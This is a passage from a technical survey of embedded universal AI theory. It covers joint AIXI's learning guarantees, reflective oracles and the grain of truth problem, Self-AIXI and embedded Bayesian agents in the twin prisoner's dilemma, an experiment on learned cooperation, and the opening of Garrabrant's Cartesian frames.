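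Infinite total error can matter to an agent with a distant horizon. On some sequences, the normalized predictor becomes almost certain that the rule will hold at the next step, but assigns zero probability to the rule holding forever. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that such sequences are uncomputable, and that any computable random process has zero probability of producing one. They also note that the total error is bounded if the predictor treats the other bits as inputs, as AIXI treats its actions.

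It is unknown whether ordinary normalized induction also learns environments that respond at random, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor with access to a reflective oracle converges in both the deterministic and the random case. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

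### What joint AIXI's own actions would do

Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions joint AIXI would take, so they let an adversary choose them. The adversary can choose any sequence of actions, including one designed to exploit the gaps in ξ. Joint AIXI, which chooses actions to gain reward, may never produce such a sequence.

The copying environment shows how much this assumption matters. Its reward equals the action, so the best policy is to send 1 every time. If joint AIXI ever settles on that policy, the rest of its history is 11 11 11…, which is computable, and ξ learns it quickly. The harmful sequences are uncomputable, so they contain infinitely many 0s. Joint AIXI would have to keep giving up rewards to produce such a sequence, though nobody has proved that it won't. In harder environments, the best actions may be difficult to predict, so this reasoning does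 not apply.

It is an open question whether joint AIXI learns as reliably as AIXI. A proof that it does would show that its predictions converge quickly in every environment that AIXI considers, when joint AIXI itself chooses the actions. The proof would have to use some property of those choices, because the infinite total errors that Bauwens and Kuznetsov found rule out a proof that works for every action sequence. A disproof would give an environment in which joint AIXI's choices produce a sequence that it fails to learn.

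Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs. The alternative is to use reflective oracles to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent's own policy.

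## Reflective oracles: agents that can have each other as hypotheses

Joint AIXI may fail to learn because its own history may lie outside its hypotheses. Standard AIXI has the same problem when its environment contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is.

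Giving the agents more computing power does not help. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reveals whether an ordinary program will ever stop. An agent with this device could predict every ordinary program but not, in general, another agent with the same device. Kusum explains that universal predictors have this problem with every deterministic oracle. A stronger oracle enlarges the set of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger set needs a still stronger oracle. Reflective oracles avoid this regress by answering some questions at random.

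### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met the same difficulty in another form. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the others. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether players could learn to play one. Their players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and respond optimally to their beliefs about their opponents. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the opponents actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

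This condition is realizability applied to opponents. It is hard to meet because a player's best strategy depends on its beliefs, and the opponent must have given that strategy positive probability in advance. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategy in the set an opponent is using.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose every strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and defects forever afterwards. A player who expects the opponent to defect at step 10 should defect at step 9, and that strategy is in the set. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's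 last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in many repeated games, no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state them roughly as follows:

1. Each player learns to predict the other.
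2. The set still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
3. For every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the first would take with at least some minimum probability.
4. Each player always has an approximate best response in the set.

In matching pennies, one of these games, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins otherwise. Anyone who can predict a deterministic player wins every round, so a deterministic strategy works poorly against an opponent who learns.

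### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider programs that can toss coins and call an oracle. A query names a program and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may itself call the oracle, so its behavior can depend on the oracle's answers. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

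- If the probability is above p, it answers 1.
- If the probability is below p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, independently on each call.

The third rule prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to always answer 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to always answer 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer at random. If the query used 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

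If a program copies the answer instead of reversing it, q can be 0, 1/2 or 1 without contradiction. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about such programs.

The oracle must also handle programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle answers as though the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. In effect, it divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, which turns a semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution.

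### Why a consistent oracle exists

One set of answers has to satisfy these rules for every program at once. To prove that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues give each query a provisional probability that the oracle answers 1, and each program a provisional probability that it outputs 1. They then define which revisions of these numbers are acceptable:

1. The number for a query must be 1 if the program's current number is above p, and 0 if it is below p. At exactly p, any number is acceptable.
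2. The number for a program must agree with its next step. If that step is a coin toss or an oracle call, the number is the average over what the program might become.

An assignment that is an acceptable revision of itself gives a reflective oracle. A generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an assignment exists.

The program that reverses its answer shows why the randomness matters. The required answer is 1 when q is below 1/2 and 0 when q is above 1/2. If the oracle had to choose 0 or 1 at q = 1/2, the required answer would never equal q. The tie rule allows any value from 0 to 1 there, so the required answer can equal q at 1/2.

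### Matching pennies with an oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with a single query. Let U(0) and U(1) be the actions' expected utilities, scaled between 0 and 1. The agent asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2 does so more than half the time, and it takes the answer as its action. It chooses the better action if there is one and may randomize if they tie.

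In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. For the first player, heads is worth y and tails is worth 1 − y, so its program outputs 1 with probability y. For the second player, heads is worth 1 − x and tails is worth x, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

| If y is | The first player shows | The second player then shows | Consistent? |
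|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Heads, so x = 1 | Tails, so y = 0 | No |
| Below 1/2 | Tails, so x = 0 | Heads, so y = 1 | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | Either side | Either side, if x is also 1/2 | Yes |

Both players therefore show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. If they instead simulated each other to predict the other's choice, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever choose.

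The random answers need not be fair coin tosses. If a match on tails were worth half as much to the first player as a match on heads, the second player would show heads a third of the time. Heads and tails would then each be worth 1/3 to the first player, since 1 · 1/3 = 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries consistently. Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, if two drivers must choose the same side of the road, one oracle sends both to the left and another sends both to the right. The oracle therefore selects the equilibrium. The players do not have to learn anything, because they already know the game and each other's programs.

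### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, extended the idea to agents that learn. Their hypotheses are programs that may call the oracle and that output the next bit when given the bits so far. The predictor must not get stuck when a hypothesis runs forever, so it replaces each program with one that only asks the oracle about it:

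1. Ask whether the original program outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, output the answer and stop.
3. On tails, replace 1/2 with 3/4 if the answer was 1, or with 1/4 if it was 0. Then repeat, halving the interval each time.

If the original outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the answers begin 1, 0, 1, 1. The replacement outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7, and it is certain to stop eventually.

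To predict the next bit, the predictor picks a replacement program at random according to the programs' prior weights. It keeps the program with probability equal to the chance that the program would have produced the bits so far, and otherwise picks again. It then runs the program it kept. If two hypotheses start with equal weight and give the past bits probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the predictor keeps the first four times as often as the second, as Bayes' rule requires.

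The predictor is itself a program that calls the oracle, so it can reason about worlds that contain it. One such world always outputs the bit that the predictor considers less likely, so a deterministic forecaster would be wrong every time. The reflective predictor's forecast converges to 1/2, which is correct, because neither bit is then less likely and the world's output is random. Fallenstein and colleagues report that the predictor converges to the true probabilities in every environment that a program with the oracle can compute.

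Reflective AIXI plans with these beliefs in the same way that AIXI plans with its own, and its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. Wyeth and Hutter point out that its learning problem is realizable, so there is no reason to treat its actions as if an adversary chose them, which is how they treated joint AIXI's actions.

The predictor can also learn a rule that covers only part of the world. Suppose the chance of rain after a humid day is always between 0.6 and 0.8, and nothing else about the weather follows a known rule. Kusum proves that the forecasts after humid days almost surely approach this range. If a 20-bit program describes the rule, the forecasts miss the range by more than 0.1 on at most about 700 days on average, ignoring a constant. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies its forecasts and moves any that fall outside the range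 to the nearer end. A program with the oracle can compute this hypothesis, so the predictor cannot do much worse than the hypothesis does.

Kusum's result on calibration holds for every sequence of bits, including those that no hypothesis describes. If the predictor keeps giving forecasts close to 70%, the predicted event happens close to 70% of the time in the long run. Bayesian predictors in general do not have this guarantee when the truth is not among their hypotheses.

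### A class that contains its own best agents

Leike and colleagues used these ideas to solve the grain of truth problem. They fix one reflective oracle and take the class of all environments that programs with this oracle can generate. The weighted average over the class, with the oracle filling in any missing probability, is itself in the class. Each environment in the class has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can compute. An agent that acts optimally under the average is therefore computable with the oracle. A computable game that includes several such agents still belongs to the class.

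A program with the oracle may have to randomize to act optimally. A deterministic optimal policy always exists, but the program usually cannot compute one, because it cannot tell when two actions are exactly equally good.

The fixed-point proof does not show how to find a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one in the limit. At stage k, the algorithm takes the first k queries on a list of all queries and rounds each answer to a multiple of 2^−k. It then runs the programs for k steps and checks whether their behavior contradicts the answers. If some extension to the next stage passes the check, the algorithm adopts it. Otherwise, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each stage has only finitely many options, and the fixed-point proof guarantees that some path never fails, so every answer eventually settles.

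Reflective oracles therefore can't be used to decide whether programs halt. If a program could use one this way, it could calculate the oracle's answer about the program's own behavior without asking for that answer, and then do the opposite.

Reflective AIXI therefore also has an anytime algorithm, one that gives a preliminary decision whenever it is stopped. Leike and Hutter found such an algorithm only for a version of AIXI that accepts nearly optimal actions. In this sense, reflective AIXI is easier to compute than AIXI, even though its hypotheses include agents like itself.

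### Playing unknown games

A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three, though the second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither player changes its pattern, because both have priors like those in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which make them expect a reward of 0 forever if they do. They therefore never reach an equilibrium, although both are Bayesian and each has the true environment among its hypotheses.

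Thompson sampling fixes this by adding exploration. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. It sometimes acts on a hypothesis it considers unlikely, so it can discover that a feared punishment does not exist. The length of each period depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a period must last 22 steps to cover 90% of the total weight of all remaining steps. The periods must cover a growing share of that weight over time.

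Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for every ε above 0, the probability that a given agent is within ε of a best response converges to 1. The agents do not need to know at the start that other agents exist. The result covers any computable game, repeated or not.

However, the theorem compares an agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent can meet this standard even after its exploration has caused a permanent loss. The agents also need not learn good responses to situations that never arise.

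### Known games and the impossibility results

Leike and colleagues also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian agents in known repeated games. Wyeth and colleagues, a group that includes Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had neither proved this nor constructed the required class of strategies. They released a full proof in August 2025 and extended the framework from two actions to any finite number. Their work covers two settings:

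| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| What players know at the start | Their own payoffs, and that they will see everyone's actions | Only that programs with the oracle can compute their surroundings |
| How they choose | Best response to their beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| Long-run result | Play almost surely comes close to that of an approximate equilibrium | Each player is very likely to be near a best response |

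In the known game, each player models its opponents with a mixture that gives some weight to every strategy a program with the oracle can compute. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. They randomize because they approach a tie and the oracle breaks ties at random, not because Bayesian reasoning requires it.

The class avoids Nachbar's impossibility result by violating the third condition. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, at step t, asks the oracle what the t-th program on a list would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list. The new strategy is certain to act differently from each one at the step matching its place on the list, so none of them can imitate it throughout.

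Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another objection in 2001. If nature adds a small random amount to each payoff, two actions will almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players will not randomize. Players who don't randomize are either predictable, which lets their opponents exploit them, or impossible for their opponents to learn to predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to create exact ties. This defends the theorem but also shows how much the equilibrium depends on the oracle.

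The players must also use the same oracle. If one driver used an oracle that sends both to the left and the other used one that sends both to the right, they would collide. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts its own actions, and perhaps for members of the same culture.

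### What remains dualistic

Reflective AIXI can represent a world that contains a copy of itself, but it still acts on that world only through fixed channels. Its environment can query the oracle for what the agent would do in any situation, but it cannot measure the heat from the agent's computer. Reflective AIXI therefore still cannot model the Heating Up game.

The agent can also still compute without limit and without using any resources. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent approach to embeddedness, but call this its main serious limitation. They also say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Real systems will have to predict one another while uncertain about mathematical facts, including what each other's programs will output.

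Nothing in the world can change the agent's policy either. Reflective AIXI could predict that a falling anvil will destroy the computer that runs another agent, but it still has the anvil problem when it plans its own actions.

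## Self-predicting agents and cooperation between similar agents

Reflective AIXI can predict other agents like itself, but it doesn't predict its own actions when it plans. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Elliot Catt and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own next action. In later work, each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the agent and its environment, so the agent's choices become evidence about other agents that reason as it does. Two copies of such an agent can cooperate in a game where standard game theory predicts that they will betray each other.

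### Improving on one's own predicted behavior

Self-AIXI weighs hypotheses about its environment by how well they predict its percepts, and hypotheses about its own policy by how well they predict its past actions. The weighted average of these policies, ζ, is its forecast of its own behavior. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will behave as ζ predicts afterward.

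AIXI searches through every possible plan, whereas Self-AIXI chooses only its next action and uses ζ, its model of its own behavior, to predict the actions that follow. Each choice is a small improvement on the behavior ζ predicts. These improved actions become part of the history, so ζ learns to predict them, and the next improvement starts from a better forecast.

Suppose an agent repeatedly plays a game that pays 1 only if it presses the correct one of two buttons three times in a row. It knows which buttons are correct, but predicts that it will have only a 1/2 chance of pressing the correct one at each later step. It can also take a small payment instead of starting the game. It counts only the reward from the current game.

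- If the payment is 0.2, the agent starts, because pressing the correct button is worth 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.25. It then presses correctly each time and wins. Once it expects to press correctly nine times in ten, starting is worth 0.81.
- If the payment is 0.3, the agent takes it every time and never finds out that it would have won.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to choose as well as AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that its set of policy hypotheses includes its own policy. They did not construct such a set, but reflective oracles provide one. Another assumption, which rules out cases like the second game, is roughly that the agent does not underestimate itself much more after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. Wyeth objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion".

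Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses satisfy the second assumption. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues disproved this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025). They showed that, with a suitably chosen universal machine, even an agent that uses the universal prior can fail to approach the policy that is best according to its own beliefs. Looking further ahead would help in the button game, because an agent that plans two presses before relying on its forecast assigns starting a value of 1/2 and so turns down the 0.3. But the disproof covers every fixed number of planned steps, so Meulemans and colleagues let that number grow without limit to guarantee convergence.

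### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI updates its two sets of beliefs separately, so its own actions give it no evidence about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues merge the two sets. Each hypothesis is a universe λ, a single distribution over both the agent's actions and its percepts. The weighted average of all the universes, ρ, predicts the next action from the history and the next percept from the history and the latest action.

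An embedded Bayesian agent plans with ρ in the same way that joint AIXI plans with its prior, and both update the weights of the universes after actions as well as percepts. The difference is that Meulemans and colleagues choose a set of universes that includes those that contain such agents. They also require ρ to give every finite history a positive probability, as joint AIXI's prior does, and including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

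If every universe is deterministic, an agent considering an action rules out all the universes in which it would do something else. It chooses the action for which the remaining universes give the highest average reward. It therefore acts as though its choice determined which universe it lives in, even if the true universe determined that choice from the start.

This way of choosing leads to different behavior only if the agent's policy carries information about the rest of the universe. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it often does, because agents may have a common origin, like several AI systems built on the same model, or may have arrived at the same solution to similar problems. The agent can then reason that "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations".

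The degree of similarity between a policy π and an environment ν compares the weight of the universe that combines them with the weight it would have if the two were independent:

S = log₂ [w(π and ν)/(w(π) · w(ν))].

For example, suppose the environment contains one other agent, and each of the two agents either always cooperates or always defects.

| Agent's policy | Other agent's policy | Weight | Weight if independent | S, in bits |
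|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.32 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.32 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

The weighted average of the last column, about 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between policy and environment. It measures how much you learn about one by knowing the other. If policy and environment are independent, the mutual information is 0, and the agent behaves exactly like one that considers itself separate from its environment.

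Joint beliefs can also improve predictions. A Bayesian predictor's total loss has an upper limit that depends on the weight of the true hypothesis. With independent weights, this limit is 2 bits whether or not the two agents match. With joint weights, it is 1.32 bits when they match and 3.32 bits when they differ. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the joint predictor does at least as well as the independent one when results are averaged over the universes by their joint weights.

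### Why a simplicity prior links the agent to its environment

A designer could choose weights like those in the table by hand, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior always contains such links. For every choice of universal machine, the mutual information between policy and environment is positive under this prior, and there are pairs with arbitrarily high degrees of similarity.

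The proof uses the fact that a program can use the same component twice. Suppose the agent and another agent in its environment share a planning procedure that takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing the two agents separately takes about 2,000 bits. A program for the whole universe can describe the procedure once and run it for both agents, so it needs only a little more than 1,000 bits. The degree of similarity is roughly the saving, about 1,000 bits, and it grows with the length of the shared procedure. The difficult part of the proof is accounting for all the other programs that generate the same universe, because their weights count too.

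The theorem shows that independence between agent and environment is an extra assumption, which a simplicity prior does not make. This does not imply that the prior favors cooperation, because positive mutual information can be very small and can come from dissimilar as well as similar behavior. For example, a universe in which the other agent runs the same procedure and then does the opposite also has a short description.

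### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself and knows that it is doing so. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the other agent does, defecting pays 1 more than cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and both agents get 1.

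The self-predicting agent compares the outcomes it should expect after each choice. Let p be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is.

- Cooperating is worth 2p.
- Defecting is worth p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p.

Cooperating is better when 2p > 3 − 2p, that is, when p > 3/4. Against an exact copy, p is 1, so cooperating is worth 2, defecting is worth 1, and both agents cooperate.

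Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 in either column of the table, while the other agent's cooperation raises it by 2. Cooperating therefore gives a higher expected payoff if the agent's choice is informative enough to raise the probability that the other agent cooperates by more than 1/2. At the threshold, p = 3/4, that probability is 3/4 if the agent cooperates and 1/4 if it defects, a difference of exactly 1/2.

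Meulemans and colleagues then consider agents that do not know they are copies. Each gives prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other agent has the same policy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior over policies. They play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. Only the copy hypothesis links their choices, so an agent cooperates once it assigns that hypothesis a probability above 1/2.

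With no history, this requires α > 1/2. But two agents with the same prior and the same rule for breaking ties always make the same choice, and each match is evidence that they are copies. After k rounds of mutual defection, the belief that the other agent is a copy is

α/(α + (1 − α)m),

where m is the prior probability that an independent policy would have defected in all k rounds. In this example, α is 0.1 and m halves with each of the first few rounds.

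| Mutual defections so far | m | Belief that the other is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But if policies that always defect against a defector make up a quarter of the prior, m never falls below 1/4, the belief never rises above 0.31, and the agents defect forever. Under the theory, the prior therefore determines whether the agents end up cooperating or defecting.

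Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favors a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is true of any particular pair, but there are far more pairs of different agents than of identical ones, and together they may have as much total prior weight. The size of α then depends on how many bits it takes to express "use the same agent twice" on the universal machine, so the argument does not guarantee that α is large enough.

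### Embedded equilibria

Cooperation between twins is not a Nash equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium each player assumes that changing its own choice would not change what the others do. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium without this assumption.

A subjective embedded equilibrium consists of a policy and a set of beliefs about the universe for each agent. It has two conditions:

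1. Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs.
2. Each agent's beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that can actually happen when all the agents follow their policies.

In an approximate version, these probabilities may be off by up to ε.

The twins' cooperation meets both conditions. Suppose each agent gives probability 0.99 to mutual cooperation and 0.01 to mutual defection. It then expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. As the probability of mutual defection shrinks towards 0, these expectations stay the same, and in the limit each agent correctly predicts that both will cooperate.

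In the subjective version, each agent can have its own view of what would happen if it acted differently. In an embedded equilibrium, all agents know the environment and one another's policies, and they agree on a distribution q over the universes that nature or a designer allows. When an agent considers an action it would never take, it uses q to predict what the others would do. If q covers only universes with identical agents, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If the agents are independent under q, the embedded equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria.

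The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which the players know their payoffs and see every action. Suppose each agent's beliefs give positive probability to every history and contain a grain of truth. Then for every ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. If all the agents also start with the same beliefs about universes, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

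The grain of truth must cover the whole universe, including the agent's own policy, and reflective oracles can supply it. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about ρ's own forecasts. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not redistribute missing probability, but programs may consult it only a limited number of times per output. Agents that use it must therefore approximate long-term planning, and they must all have the same prior.

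### Beliefs about actions never taken

An agent can correctly predict what happens and still have wrong beliefs about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents also have to learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent might never open a door because it expects a reward of 0 forever if it does, as with the bad priors that Leike and Hutter constructed.

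Subjective Nash equilibria have the same weakness, but self-prediction may make it worse. To keep the door shut, an ordinary agent would have to believe that opening it has terrible effects, while an embedded agent could also do so because it believes that only agents in terrible universes open doors. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to make these agents explore, but leave this to future work.

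Wyeth ran into a similar difficulty with self-reflective AIXI, the agent he prefers to joint AIXI. It has a reflective oracle, chooses only its next action and predicts the later ones. It can learn to allow for interference that occasionally replaces its chosen action with a random one. Unlike hardened AIXI, it would not compensate for a fault that always swapped two of its actions, and would keep choosing the one it wanted carried out.

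In the island example, such an agent might never jump because it doubts its later choices. Wyeth therefore looked for a condition under which planning one step ahead would be nearly as good as planning everything. His condition, self-trust, is that the agent gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that it will keep following its own decision rule in the true environment, which he assumes is deterministic. He set out to prove that for a small enough δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best.

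Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate actions it does not take. He doubts the theorem is true as stated, though a special "cooperative" oracle might repair it. The button game suggests why self-trust is not enough. An agent that always takes the 0.3 can be certain, and correct, that it will continue to do so, without knowing how well it would press the buttons if it started.

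Wyeth also compared joint beliefs about actions and percepts with Self-AIXI's separate beliefs, and found that if both use reflective oracles, each assigns any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other does. With enough data, Self-AIXI can therefore learn the links that an embedded agent assumes, and an embedded agent can learn that there are none. In a one-round game, neither agent has time to learn, so each acts on its starting beliefs.

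### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would object that the twin's cooperation is no reason to cooperate, because neither agent's choice affects the other's. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. On this view, the agent should judge each action as if something outside the universe had set it, leaving everything the action does not cause unchanged.

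Meulemans and colleagues reply that this is the right method for an agent that is separate from the system it is modeling. An embedded agent's deliberation is one of the processes in the universe, and nothing outside intervenes in it. An agent that treats its choice as an outside intervention has to ignore the evidence that choice provides, which can make its predictions less accurate and leave it with 1 instead of 2. They also have a practical reason for their approach, since today's large prediction models estimate the probability of what comes next given what came before, and it is hard to make them simulate an outside intervention.

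The reply is right that the twin will make the same choice, but a causal theorist can accept that prediction and still deny that it should guide the decision. The reply also does not address the kitten problem, in which evidential reasoning leads an agent to refuse a kitten because petting it would be a sign of infection. Twins that reason evidentially get more than twins that reason causally, but evidential reasoning does not have that advantage in every case where an action is evidence of something it cannot change.

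An agent can also cooperate without evidential reasoning if it has a false belief about causes. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary agent whose hypotheses include an environment that copies its action. If this hypothesis has prior probability α, the agent starts to cooperate at the same threshold as the embedded agent, because it believes that its cooperation makes the other agent cooperate. Only the embedded agent describes the game correctly. Meulemans and colleagues add that simplicity is a reason to expect identical agents, while a copying environment is harder to justify.

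They also compare their approach with functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. This requires knowing what would have happened if a fixed algorithm had returned a different output, and nobody has satisfactorily defined what that means. An embedded Bayesian agent avoids the problem by being uncertain which policy it is running. But it becomes more certain as it learns, and its beliefs about the alternatives then depend on tiny probabilities that it gets little evidence about.

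### Experiments with learning agents

In February 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, including Meulemans, tested whether trained agents learn to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they trained neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network chose its actions based on everything that had happened so far in the current game.

The learning agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Each program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agents were not told which kind of opponent they were facing.

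Weis and colleagues compared two training methods. A2C, a standard method, adjusts a policy directly from rewards. Predictive policy improvement, which resembles Self-AIXI, trains a network to predict the agent's actions, observations and rewards. The method multiplies the predicted probability of each action by exp(β · Q), where Q is the action's estimated value and β controls the size of the adjustment. The network then trains on games played with the adjusted policy.

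For example, suppose the network predicts cooperation and defection with probability 1/2 each and estimates their values at 2 and 1. If β is 1, the agent cooperates about 73% of the time. If the network learns to predict this rate and its value estimates stay the same, the next adjustment raises the rate to about 88%.

With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. The results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds. Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead:

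- The agents learned at the start of each game whether they were facing another learning agent or a program, and in the second case they also saw the program's five numbers.
- The agents trained only against another learning agent. This version also left out the initial training on games between random programs.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation through extortion, in which one player makes cooperation the other's best reply but keeps the larger share of the gains. They tested this explanation in three stages with the predictive method:

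1. An agent that trained only against the simple programs learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and respond with the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, getting more reward by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
3. They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and further training strengthened this until both cooperated.

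The experiments show that agents trained separately for their own reward can learn to cooperate if they meet varied opponents. These results are not evidence for the reasoning in the twin prisoner's dilemma. A2C agents learned to cooperate without a model that predicts their own actions, and predictive agents that trained only against each other defected, even though they used the same method. Players in a 100-round game can also reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds, which gives even dissimilar players a reason to cooperate. A single round between copies would be a more direct test, because neither could respond to what the other had done.

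## Models that do not fix the boundary between agent and environment

Most of the models described so far fix a division between the agent and the rest of the world. Self-predicting agents still exchange actions and percepts with an environment, and the automaton in a grid of cells has a boundary that must count as its input. Two other proposals do not fix this division. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe what an agent could do under any chosen division of the world into agent and environment. A causal test from DeepMind starts with a set of measurable variables and uses experiments to look for agents.

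### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, starts with a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W has three parts:

- A, a set of options for the agent
- E, a set of options for the environment
- a function that takes one option a from A and one option e from E and returns a possible world, a · e

A finite frame is a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. It resembles a payoff table in game theory, but its entries are worlds. It has no time steps, channels or rewards. Garrabrant derives counterparts of actions and observations from the pattern of entries.

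In his example, a person goes out with an umbrella (u) or with none (n), in rain (r) or sun (s).

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | ur | us |
| Leave it | nr | ns |

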